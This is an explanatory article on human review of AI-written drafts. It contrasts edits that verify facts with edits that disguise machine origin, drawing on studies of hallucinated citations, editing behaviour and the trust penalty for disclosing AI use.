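# When reviewers edit AI output to hide its origin rather than check its correctness

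## What a reviewer of an AI draft can do

In human review of AI-written text, a person reads a language model's draft and changes it where needed before anyone publishes it or acts on it. State agencies, prosecutors, law firms and marketing departments all use human review, mostly because the draft may contain mistakes. But a reviewer can also spend the time editing the draft so that it no longer reads as machine-written. It is hard to tell afterwards which the reviewer did, because in both cases a person opened the file, changed some words and approved it. People disagree about whether hiding a text's origin weakens oversight or is harmless as long as the content is right.

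### Why fluent text can be false

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge collection of text which words tend to follow which. It writes an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Many products now add a web search, but the model still writes the sentences, and a sentence reads just as smoothly when it contains a wrong number.

Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern lets them work out a stranger's birthday. When Kalai's team asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

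Their proof goes through an easier task: sorting statements into valid and invalid, from a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a set probability. The model's error rate in writing (err) then has a floor that depends on its error rate in sorting (err_sort):

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

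Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Both are small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nobody can tell whether a birthday is right without having seen it before, so the model makes errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

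Later training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Training also uses the preferences of human raters, who, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

Sources can be wrong in the same way. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references that give the wrong authors, year or journal for a real paper. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references and could not confirm 11.4 to 56.8 percent of them, depending on the model. These were mostly small models from 2025 working without search, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading systems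 of late 2026.

Finished documents are better evidence, since their authors had the chance to check them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated how many more matched no known work than the rate before chatbots would predict. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the four collections they studied. Most of the affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones, so someone who looks up two or three references could easily miss the invented ones.

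### The person in between

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, describes human review as the safeguard people most often propose for AI in high-stakes work. Chatbot companies take a looser approach, warning that the system can make mistakes and recommending that users check anything important. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this leaves much of the oversight to the users.

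In the stricter arrangement, called *human in the loop*, a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the term by what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing goes out, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the output goes out anyway, the person is a "switch", and the term is human *on* the loop. For example, an editor who must click Approve before a press release appears is in the loop, while an editor who has an hour to stop a release from being sent automatically is on it.

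This definition sets no standard of attention, though European law requires more. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their terms and adds that a gate someone passes routinely provides no oversight.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of the reviewer's job, which is to confirm that the output is factually correct, appropriate for use and something the reviewer will stand behind. For low-risk internal documents, the reviewer checks names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references, citations and conclusions, but not style. Yet Oregon also lets ordinary approvals, such as signing or sending a document, satisfy the requirement in many cases, and a signature doesn't show whether the signer checked any facts. A sample policy on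 Salesforce's training page *Use human in the loop practices in your business* puts brand voice, accuracy, ethics and legal compliance under one "human review", so a reviewer who fixes only the voice has still formally done part of the review.

Prose is also harder to check than most outputs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* contrasts it with the score from a narrow tool of known accuracy, where the person only has to decide whether the score makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model produces a long, polished analysis of the kind the analyst would otherwise have written. Checking it properly means redoing much of the work, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. The paper concludes that having a human in the loop is "conceptually incoherent" for many such tasks. That seems about right for a long synthesis of documents the reviewer has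 not read, but too strong for a one-paragraph notice with two facts.

### Verifying, disguising and style edits

A reviewer's edits to an AI draft can differ in purpose. A *verifying edit* changes a claim that the reviewer has checked and found wrong, unsupported or misleading. A *disguising edit* is meant to keep readers or software from recognising the text as AI-written. A *style edit* is meant to improve clarity, tone or personal voice, not to hide where the text came from.

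Researchers who study revision sort edits by purpose. In *Making Revisions Understandable*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) survey this work and describe a common scheme in which grammar fixes and formatting preserve the meaning, while elaboration, simplification and "verification" (correcting factual errors or adding citations) change it. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) defines a style edit as one that conveys the writer's preferences, such as emotion, tone and voice. A factual edit can be as small as changing a test score from 0.56 to 0.54, the example given in *Re3* (2024), a dataset of document revisions. None of these schemes has a label for hiding a text's origin or records whether anyone checked the facts. A writer who typed 0.54 from memory would have made a factual edit, but not a verifying edit in the sense used here.

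Software that compares two versions of a text lists the insertions and deletions, but not the reasons for them. Lan and colleagues point out that the classical methods work purely on the surface. Most researchers therefore train people to read both versions and infer the editor's purpose, sometimes with the help of comments the editor left, though an editor can have two purposes at once.

### One paragraph, two reviewers

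Suppose that a council officer asks a chatbot for a paragraph about longer opening hours at the town library. The town, the library and the figures are all made up. The draft has 120 words:

> Eastmere's decision to extend library opening hours marks a pivotal step in the town's ongoing commitment to lifelong learning. Since the pilot began in March, evening visits have risen by 40 percent, underscoring the vital role that accessible public spaces play in a vibrant community. Importantly, the benefits extend beyond borrowing. According to Harlan and Price (2023), most evening visitors come to study or to use computers, not to collect books. This highlights the multifaceted nature of modern library services. The additional staffing costs £18,000 a year, which the budget can cover until next April. Taken together, these findings suggest that the council should continue the pilot for another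 year, while monitoring attendance to ensure that resources are used effectively.

The library's door counter shows a rise of 14 percent, not 40. And there is no such work as Harlan and Price (2023).

Reviewer A thinks the paragraph sounds like a chatbot. A replaces "marks a pivotal step in" with "fits", cuts "ongoing" and "Importantly", replaces everything from "underscoring" to "vibrant community" with "which is good news for the town", deletes the sentence about the multifaceted nature of library services, and changes the final "effectively" to "well". These edits remove 30 of the original words and make the paragraph read better, but it still includes the 40 percent figure and cites Harlan and Price.

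Reviewer B checks the draft against the door-counter figures and changes 40 to 14. B then searches for "Harlan and Price (2023)" and finds nothing, but discovers that the library's own visitor survey supports the sentence, so B cites the survey instead.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the draft changed | 30 of 120 (25%) | 5 of 120 (about 4%) |
| False figure | Still there | Corrected |
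| Invented source | Still there | Replaced with a real one |
| Sounds like a chatbot | Less than before | As much as before |

Anyone who judged the two reviewers by the amount of editing would rate A six times as thorough. Preferring light editors would not work either, because a reviewer who checks every claim in a sound draft and one who never reads it would both leave it unchanged.

A count of edits misses the work of deciding that a sentence needs no correction. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) treat the number of edits, the mental effort and the time taken as separate measures. They had eight professional editors correct 17,367 sentences for grammar and timed each sentence. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting was among the things that affected the time most. The study covered grammar, and looking up a source presumably takes longer than checking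 grammar.

A's deletion of the sentence about the "multifaceted nature of modern library services" could also have served any of the three purposes, and the resulting paragraph would be identical in each case. It was a verifying edit if A looked for support in the visitor survey and found none, a disguising edit if A had heard that "multifaceted" is a sign of chatbot writing, and a style edit if A just thought the sentence was padding.

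Something close to Reviewer A's result came before a Delaware court in 2026. In a letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will describes a brief that a lawyer filed after using a generative AI tool to revise its text. The other side found fictitious citations and made-up quotations. The next day, the lawyer's team filed a corrected brief that kept false statements of law but removed the quotation marks around them. One of the cases they cited is real but does not contain the principle they drew from it. The lawyer had already admitted using AI, so the team was not trying to hide the text's origin. They might have deleted the quotation marks as a hurried repair or to make the problem less visible. It was unclear from the brief alone which was true, and Will ordered the lawyer to explain. The court later fined him $2,500 and did not penalise his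 firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

### How disguise could weaken oversight, and why it might not

Disguising an AI draft could take time away from checking it, remove warnings and create a false record. These are hypotheses. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to either disguise or verify the same draft.

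The simplest problem is lost checking time. If the officer has ten minutes for the library paragraph and spends eight making it sound human, two are left to check the door counter and Harlan and Price. Vadehra and colleagues provide some support for this, since paraphrasing and punctuation changes, which make up much of the work of disguising a draft, were among the edits that most affected their editors' time. This applies only when the reviewer's time is fixed, because a reviewer with a free afternoon can do both jobs.

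Removing the signs of AI writing can deprive the next reader of a warning. A councillor who notices "pivotal" and "multifaceted" may suspect a chatbot and look up the source, but has less reason to after A's edits. This only matters if signs of AI writing tend to accompany errors, and in scientific papers they do, at least loosely. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and found more invented references in manuscripts with higher estimated AI use; across subfields the correlation was 0.44. However, a councillor's hunch may be much less accurate than a statistical estimate.

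A review creates a false record when it leads other people to think the text was checked more carefully than it was. With tracked changes on, A's version looks heavily edited, and A's approval is filed as human review, so the next person may check less. Documents do pass review without being properly checked. In July 2026 the Law Gazette reported on extradition appeals in which the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, had filed inaccurate citations that probably came from AI. The service told the court that the critical failing was the reviewing lawyer's, who had not properly checked the document before it was filed. Similarly, in science publishing, Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. Neither case is reported to have involved disguise. They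 show that a review can leave a reassuring record without much checking, but not that disguise makes this more common.

These harms can occur separately. A humanizer, software that rewrites AI text to pass as human, runs in seconds and so takes almost no time away from the reviewer's checking, but it could still remove the warnings.

The rival view is that a text's origin doesn't matter if its content is correct. The High Court of England and Wales took roughly this view of lawyers' duties in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), saying that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. Will likewise called the use of generative AI in court filings "not inherently problematic", provided that the lawyer carefully verifies the output. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026)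 takes the same view of academic writing and treats the invented references as the problem. On this view, A's failing was to leave two errors in, and changing the 30 words didn't matter. A reviewer who made B's five changes and then A's thirty would have done nothing wrong. Someone worried about disguise can accept all of this and still disagree about whether people who set out to disguise a draft also make B's five changes, and about what happens to the errors that even a careful reviewer misses.

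Rewriting might even help a reviewer catch errors, because rewording a sentence usually requires understanding it, while approving one can take only a glance. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, a set of eye-tracking experiments, medical students who read for comprehension spent longer re-reading inaccurate statements than accurate ones. When they skimmed, accuracy made no significant difference. A reviewer who works out what the library paragraph means and then rewrites it may read like the students who were trying to understand, and stop at the 40 percent, while one who only scans for "pivotal" may read more like the students who skimmed. The students weren't editing, though, so we don't know which kind of reading a reviewer does when trying to disguise a draft's origin.

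## What people change when they edit AI drafts

Researchers have recorded scientists, students, fiction writers and doctors editing AI drafts. In one experiment people edited text to seem human, but in most studies the researchers asked nobody to hide anything. The participants had to get an abstract accepted, make a eulogy sound like themselves or finish a patient's notes. Outside medicine, they mostly reworded and cut. Few researchers counted how often an edit corrected a mistake.

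### How edit distance works

The usual measure of how much someone has changed a draft is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the old text into the new one. A computer finds it by working through both texts from the beginning. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of the old text and the first j characters of the new one, then

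d(i, j) = min[ d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1, d(i − 1, j − 1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the last characters of the two stretches match and 1 if they don't. The three options are deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Turning a text into nothing, or nothing into a text, costs one step per character, which gives the computer its starting values.

A small table holds the whole calculation for Reviewer B's correction of the library figure from 40 to 14. Its rows are the beginnings of "40" and its columns are the beginnings of "14".

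| | nothing | 1 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the false figure has an edit distance of 2, shown in the bottom right corner. Reviewer A's replacement of "effectively" with "well" has an edit distance of 9, so it counts for more than four times as much.

Edit distance compares only the first and last versions, so it misses a sentence that someone typed and then deleted, and it counts moving a sentence roughly as deleting it and typing it again. A keystroke log records every insertion and deletion with its time.

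### Editing an abstract to get it accepted

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a randomised experiment with 297 people who had a background in computer science, most of them students. The researchers had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, extract the important sentences from 45 papers published in 2024 and write a new abstract for each paper. Each participant edited three abstracts, 891 in all, with the extracted sentences alongside. Some participants received the AI-written abstracts and others the published, human-written ones. Within each group, only some knew which kind they had. The editing page blocked copying to stop participants from having a chatbot do the editing.

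Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if one of their abstracts, picked at random, convinced at least two of its three reviewers. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one and scored how well it represented the research. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the draft.

| Draft | Participant knew the source? | Mean edit distance | Accepted |
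|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When participants did not know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters on average in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they edited it. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience helps people notice the quirks of AI text, while less experienced writers take its fluency as a sign of quality.

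In a study by Hazra and colleagues, participants who knew that their abstract was AI-written changed 35 fewer characters on average than those who didn't know, although a gap that large would appear about 18 percent of the time even if the information had no effect. Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when participants knew the source, but their own averages show the opposite. The effect was clearer for human-written abstracts, which participants edited less when they knew the source, perhaps out of deference to the experts behind a published paper.

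The researchers also conclude that perceived AI authorship, more than objective quality, drove much of the editing. Beliefs about authorship probably matter to some writers, but the experiment doesn't show that they explain most of the editing. In support of the conclusion, the abstract people received explained almost none of the variation in how much they edited, and when participants knew that a model had written the draft, those willing to use AI themselves edited less. Among those who edited AI abstracts without knowing the source, people who said they could usually recognise AI writing changed 257 characters on average, against 158 for people who said they rarely or never could. However, that gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for confidence, perceived readability, gender and education, and the second figure comes from only 27 abstracts. Telling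 people that a model wrote the text, which is the most direct test of perceived authorship, changed the average amount of editing very little.

Hazra and colleagues scored every abstract on 36 measures of style before and after editing. Compared with edits to human abstracts, edits to AI abstracts kept the topic steadier from one sentence to the next and left fewer verbs turned into nouns ("the manipulation of" for "manipulate"). When participants knew the source, their edits also made the AI abstracts less passive and moved the subject of each sentence closer to the start. In one published example, an AI abstract about three-dimensional shapes, participants changed "circumvents" to "overcomes" and "issues" to "challenges", and neither change affects what the abstract claims.

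Software could still recognise most of the AI abstracts after this editing. The researchers checked the edited versions with Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram no longer classed the abstract as AI-written in 18 percent of cases where participants hadn't known its source and 23 percent where they had, a difference that could easily be chance. Abstracts were more likely to pass as human-written when participants had changed more characters.

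The experiment can't show whether people catch errors. The researchers checked the extracted sentences by hand for factual accuracy before using them, planted no mistakes in the abstracts and did not count any that participants found. One of the six participants interviewed said they always double-check because language models hallucinate, but checking an abstract that turned out to be correct would not affect the edit distance. The payment also rewarded persuasive abstracts, and more heavily edited abstracts were somewhat more likely to be accepted, so participants had good reason to work on the wording whether or not they had checked the content.

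### What the keystrokes add

Several of the same researchers returned to the keystroke logs in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). They excluded 22 sessions in which participants seemed to have used AI, leaving 869 sessions with 236,033 edits. Because these are the same people editing the same abstracts, the study can add detail to the first one but can't independently confirm it.

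The researchers could learn little from a single keystroke, so they grouped neighbouring keystrokes into 3,941 bursts. A new burst began when the writer paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. They measured each burst's pauses, cursor direction, and mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and recorded whether it changed a word, a phrase, or at least a sentence. A clustering program sorted bursts with similar measurements into 16 groups, which the researchers named and arranged in four families.

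| Family | Share of bursts | What the writer does | Example from the library paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 30% | Replaces words or phrases | "effectively" becomes "well"; 40 becomes 14 |
| Expansion | 28% | Adds material | A new sentence on weekend visits |
| Pruning | 23% | Deletes material | "Importantly" goes |
| Restructuring | 19% | Reworks a sentence or more with several kinds of change | The costs move to the front |

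The examples, which are not from the study, show that replacing an adverb that a chatbot uses often and correcting a false figure fall into the same category of edit.

Disclosing whether an abstract was AI-written or human-written changed how the more educated participants edited. Among those with at least a master's degree, who made up 37 percent of the data, knowing that an abstract was AI-written cut the share of restructuring by 16.1 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 18.8. Knowing that an abstract was human-written had the reverse effect. Participants with a bachelor's degree or less edited both kinds of abstract in much the same way.

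Experienced writers reorganised an AI abstract when they didn't know its source, but only swapped words when they knew. Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as a stigma against AI text. The logs fit other explanations too. The writers may have thought the organisation was fine and only the wording needed work, or they may have been removing words that sounded like a chatbot because they wanted to impress a reviewer. The researchers named their categories after observable behaviour to avoid guessing what the writers were thinking, but interpreting the edits as stigma requires such a guess.

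Whatever the writers intended, their edits didn't make the AI abstracts resemble the human ones. Both before and after editing, the AI abstracts scored higher than the human ones on sentence-level clarity, such as making it obvious who does what, and lower on coherence across sentences. Edits tended to improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest, though passages with extreme scores would probably move towards the middle after almost any change.

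### Editing to sound like oneself

For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues chose writing tasks in which people care about their own voice, such as wedding vows, eulogies and letters of apology. The 81 participants supplied some invented details, and OpenAI's o4-mini used them to write a draft. The participants then spent at least two minutes editing the draft to sound like themselves. They also wrote other pieces without AI help, which gave the researchers a sample of each person's style.

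The researchers measured style with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on texts by known authors, so that texts by the same person get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with lists **a** and **b** is then the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. To compare groups of texts, the researchers divided the difference between average similarities by the typical spread of the scores.

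On this scale, editing moved the drafts a moderate distance, 0.55 towards the participants' own writing and 0.41 away from the model's. The edited drafts were still more similar to model text than to the participants' own writing by 1.43, a much larger gap than either shift. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled their own editor's unaided work. Even so, the participants rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as what they had written alone.

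The measure may understate the participants' success. They wrote the unaided pieces for different tasks, and a person's style in an apology may differ from their style in a eulogy. The program may also pick up features that neither the writer nor the reader cares about. However, Baumler and colleagues found the same incomplete change with Pangram, whose scores fell after editing, but by less than half of the typical spread.

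Some participants removed well-known signs of AI writing, including long dashes and the word "dive", and added contractions. Others changed "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling, or added religious language. One participant replaced a flowery tribute to someone's boundless generosity with "an amazing man", but others added clichés of their own. Participants were told to sound like themselves, so these were edits for style, but someone who wanted to hide the use of AI could make the same changes.

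Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31 percent of the drafts. That is a lot, given that the researchers had collected details in advance so that participants would concentrate on style. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". Such a mistake is easy to notice in one's own story, and the researchers didn't count the mistakes that participants missed, so the figure doesn't show what share of mistakes participants caught.

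### Polishing fiction and homework

The best-known list of what people fix in AI prose comes from creative writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, first asked eight trained writers to edit 200 paragraphs and name each problem in their own words. They condensed the resulting 50 labels into seven:

- clichés
- unnecessary or redundant exposition
- purple prose, meaning writing so ornate that it distracts the reader
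- poor sentence structure
- lack of specificity and detail
- awkward word choice and phrasing
- tense inconsistency

Eighteen writers then used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits. Awkward wording accounted for 28 percent of them, sentence structure for 20 percent, redundant exposition for 18 percent and clichés for 17 percent, with little difference between the three models. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages may not describe today's drafts.

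The list has no category for false statements. That works for a collection that is mostly fiction, where invented details can't be false, but it would work badly for council papers or court filings.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a program to score how similar in meaning the old and new wording were, and counted edits that scored above 0.6 as preserving meaning. About 70 percent of the edits that weren't deletions passed. But the score measures only similarity, so changing "40 percent" to "14 percent" would probably pass even if it made the sentence false.

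Writers in LAMP tended to make larger changes to paragraphs they had initially rated as worse, though the correlation between edit distance and rating was modest, at −0.31. The number of edits also varied between writers. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3.

Cutting repetition is common in other kinds of editing too. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) analysed 112 sessions in which beginners revised AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. Most of their deletions removed redundant content.

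Secondary students in one study edited AI text often, but to little effect. *Product versus Process* (Woo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 students in Hong Kong who wrote English articles with chatbots. The researchers selected students who reported taking at least half of their text from AI, and the average was 84 percent. Screen recordings from 25 students showed 266 edits to the AI text, of which 155 covered less than a sentence, title or other basic unit. One student made 11 consecutive small changes to a heading for no apparent reason. The students edited introductions most often (60 edits) and conclusions least (15).

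Teachers scored the articles without knowing which words came from AI. Most kinds of editing made little difference to the scores, but articles with more AI-written words scored higher. Woo and colleagues classified edits by their position and length, not by whether they corrected anything. The students' bias towards editing introductions should concern anyone who relies on review, since a mistake can be anywhere in a document. Part of that bias may come from the recordings, which ended with the workshop, before some students had finished.

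### When researchers count the facts

Medicine has better evidence on factual changes. Many clinics now use *ambient AI*, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes for the clinician to edit and sign. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 visits to 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Software found every changed word, and the researchers took the whole sentences around each change to judge it in context. This produced 713 units, each of which could have several labels.

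| What the edit changed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

In one of the researchers' examples, a draft prescribed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. These figures suggest that people do more than polish AI drafts, but the figures aren't a count of errors. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" also counts as a symptom edit, though the draft was only incomplete. The researchers also selected notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how many notes clinicians signed without changing or reading them.

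*Editing with AI* (2025) counts corrections separately from other edits. Doctors reviewed AI-written answers to patients' questions and edited 84 of them. They made 63 deletions of redundant details, 43 additions, 27 corrections of incorrect or ambiguous content and only 9 rewordings for clarity. One of the corrected drafts included an assurance that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye. When an answer needed editing, the draft saved doctors almost no time. Changing it directly took about 50 seconds, and writing an answer from scratch took 52.

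The contrast with the abstracts may come from what the editors already knew. A clinician who was in the room can see that a dose is wrong, and a doctor who answers questions about eye surgery knows what it involves. A council officer who has never seen the door-counter figures would have to look them up. If this explanation is right, the medical studies are a poor guide to how reviewers edit when they don't already know the answer. But it is an inference from comparing different studies, and the clinicians also had legal reasons to care about their notes.

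A measure based on content gives less weight to polishing than edit distance does. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares an AI draft of a message to a patient with one that a clinician wrote. For each sentence of the clinician's message, a language model looks for matching content in the draft. Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's content that the draft already contains, and precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician wouldn't need to remove. The final score combines them:

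F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a draft contains 8 of the clinician's 10 points and the clinician would keep half of the draft, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62. Replacing "effectively" with "well" should not change the score, because the content still matches. But because the clinician's message is the standard, a draft that repeated the clinician's own mistake would score higher for it. Someone also has to write a full reply first, which is practical for testing a system but not for everyday review.

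### Why a log of edits lacks the reasons

*What do clinicians edit* describes the changes and does not try to infer motives. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), by the same group, reports interviews with 30 clinicians about their reasons for editing. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. Some had seen drafts that gave a patient the transplant history of a spouse who was also in the room. Twenty-five mentioned making the notes complete and precise enough for their specialty, 25 mentioned billing and legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the notes more professional and quicker to read. These are counts of clinicians, not edits, so they don't show which reason was behind most of the changes.

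In the study of the notes, the researchers classified a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as an edit to language and style because it altered how certain the sentence sounded. In the interviews, clinicians explained that such changes made a statement match the evidence when a diagnosis was unconfirmed. Some also wanted legal protection, and one had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out. Adding "likely" could therefore be a verifying edit, a precaution against being sued, or both, and a log of the edits may not show which.

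Editors can object to the same passage for different reasons. In LAMP, two writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and shortened it, while the other called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the passages they chose overlapped by 0.57 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The figure fell to 0.23 when a match also required them to identify the same problem.

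In interviews, the clinicians described their habits and commented on sample edits, so their answers can't be matched to individual changes in a log. Many said a note shouldn't read like a transcript, and they replaced everyday phrases with medical terms. That makes a note look more like a clinician's own work and less like AI output. The researchers recorded this as professionalism, which it may well have been, but a clinician who wanted to conceal the AI could have given the same answer.

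## Why and how people make AI text look human

People tend to trust a writer less once they learn that AI helped, even when the work is the same. That gives anyone who edits an AI draft a reason to hide where it came from. Employers also pay people to make AI text sound human, and some writers change their style because they dislike how chatbots write or fear being falsely accused of using AI.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

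Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). More than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors, judged people or firms that did or did not disclose using AI. Disclosure reduced trust in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it.

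People might simply dislike it when someone delegates part of a job. According to a blog post by Glessmer (2025), the grading experiment accounted for this by including a professor who used a teaching assistant and another who didn't mention any help.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell even with softer disclosures, such as that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. A council that honestly labels a notice "drafted with AI and reviewed by our staff" may therefore be trusted less than one that says nothing, however good the review was.

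Trust fell even further when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), a summary on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann conclude that openness may be the better policy in the end. That depends on how likely exposure is. If disclosure costs c in trust, exposure costs e, and the chance of exposure is q, then hiding costs less on average when

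q · e < c

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust by 15 points and being found out lowers it by 30 (both figures are made up). Hiding it then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. Removing the signs of AI writing lowers that chance, so it makes hiding more attractive. This calculation leaves out honesty, workplace rules and harm to readers, which are good reasons not to hide AI use even when hiding it would preserve more trust.

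Schilke and Reimann studied the reasons for this distrust in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. When asked to elaborate, they wrote that it wasn't common practice, that the acquaintance was "taking the easy route", or that relying on AI in such a human process could seem insincere. The researchers had defined three kinds of appropriateness for them and asked how the behaviour might violate each, so the answers show what people object to but not how often they would raise each objection unprompted. In a later experiment in the paper, disclosing AI use made the behaviour seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and authentic, and so less trustworthy.

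People seem to expect this reaction. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif became interested in the subject after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use AI because of how colleagues would react, not because of problems with its output. In the first experiment, which had 497 participants, those who imagined using AI at work expected harsher judgments and were less willing to tell others about it than those who imagined using another tool.

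An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that other people judged employees who got help from AI to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than employees who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real payments, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

The penalty also appears when reviewers can see the work itself. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

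Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran a similar experiment in spring 2026 with 961 American office workers and other professionals. In *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, the company reports that participants all read the same email summarising a business proposal, with a note on how a colleague had produced it. When the note mentioned AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also says they rated the colleague "10x lazier", but it doesn't give the underlying ratings, so the figure could mean a rise from 1 to 10 percent or from 5 to 50 percent.

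It is sometimes reasonable to trust someone less for using AI. A client who can't check a report may fairly worry that a chatbot invented part of it, and may want to know how the writer worked. Lower trust is harder to justify for the code and the email, because the participants could judge the work itself, though they may have been judging the person's effort or skill.

The size of the penalty depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research in which people who used AI for social tasks drew much more criticism than those who used it to write code or organise schedules. James Everett, one of the researchers, says using AI for a social task can suggest the person cares less about it. In news writing, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compares disclosures with different levels of detail and finds that not all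 of them reduce readers' trust. So the Arizona result was consistent across 13 experiments but doesn't apply to every disclosure.

### How many people hide their AI use

These experiments show a motive for hiding AI use, but most people say they don't hide it. In an Atlassian survey of 1,006 American knowledge workers in April and May 2026, 94 percent said they used AI at work, and nearly 80 percent said they were entirely open about it with their managers and colleagues. About a fifth were less than fully open, though some of them may just not have mentioned it.

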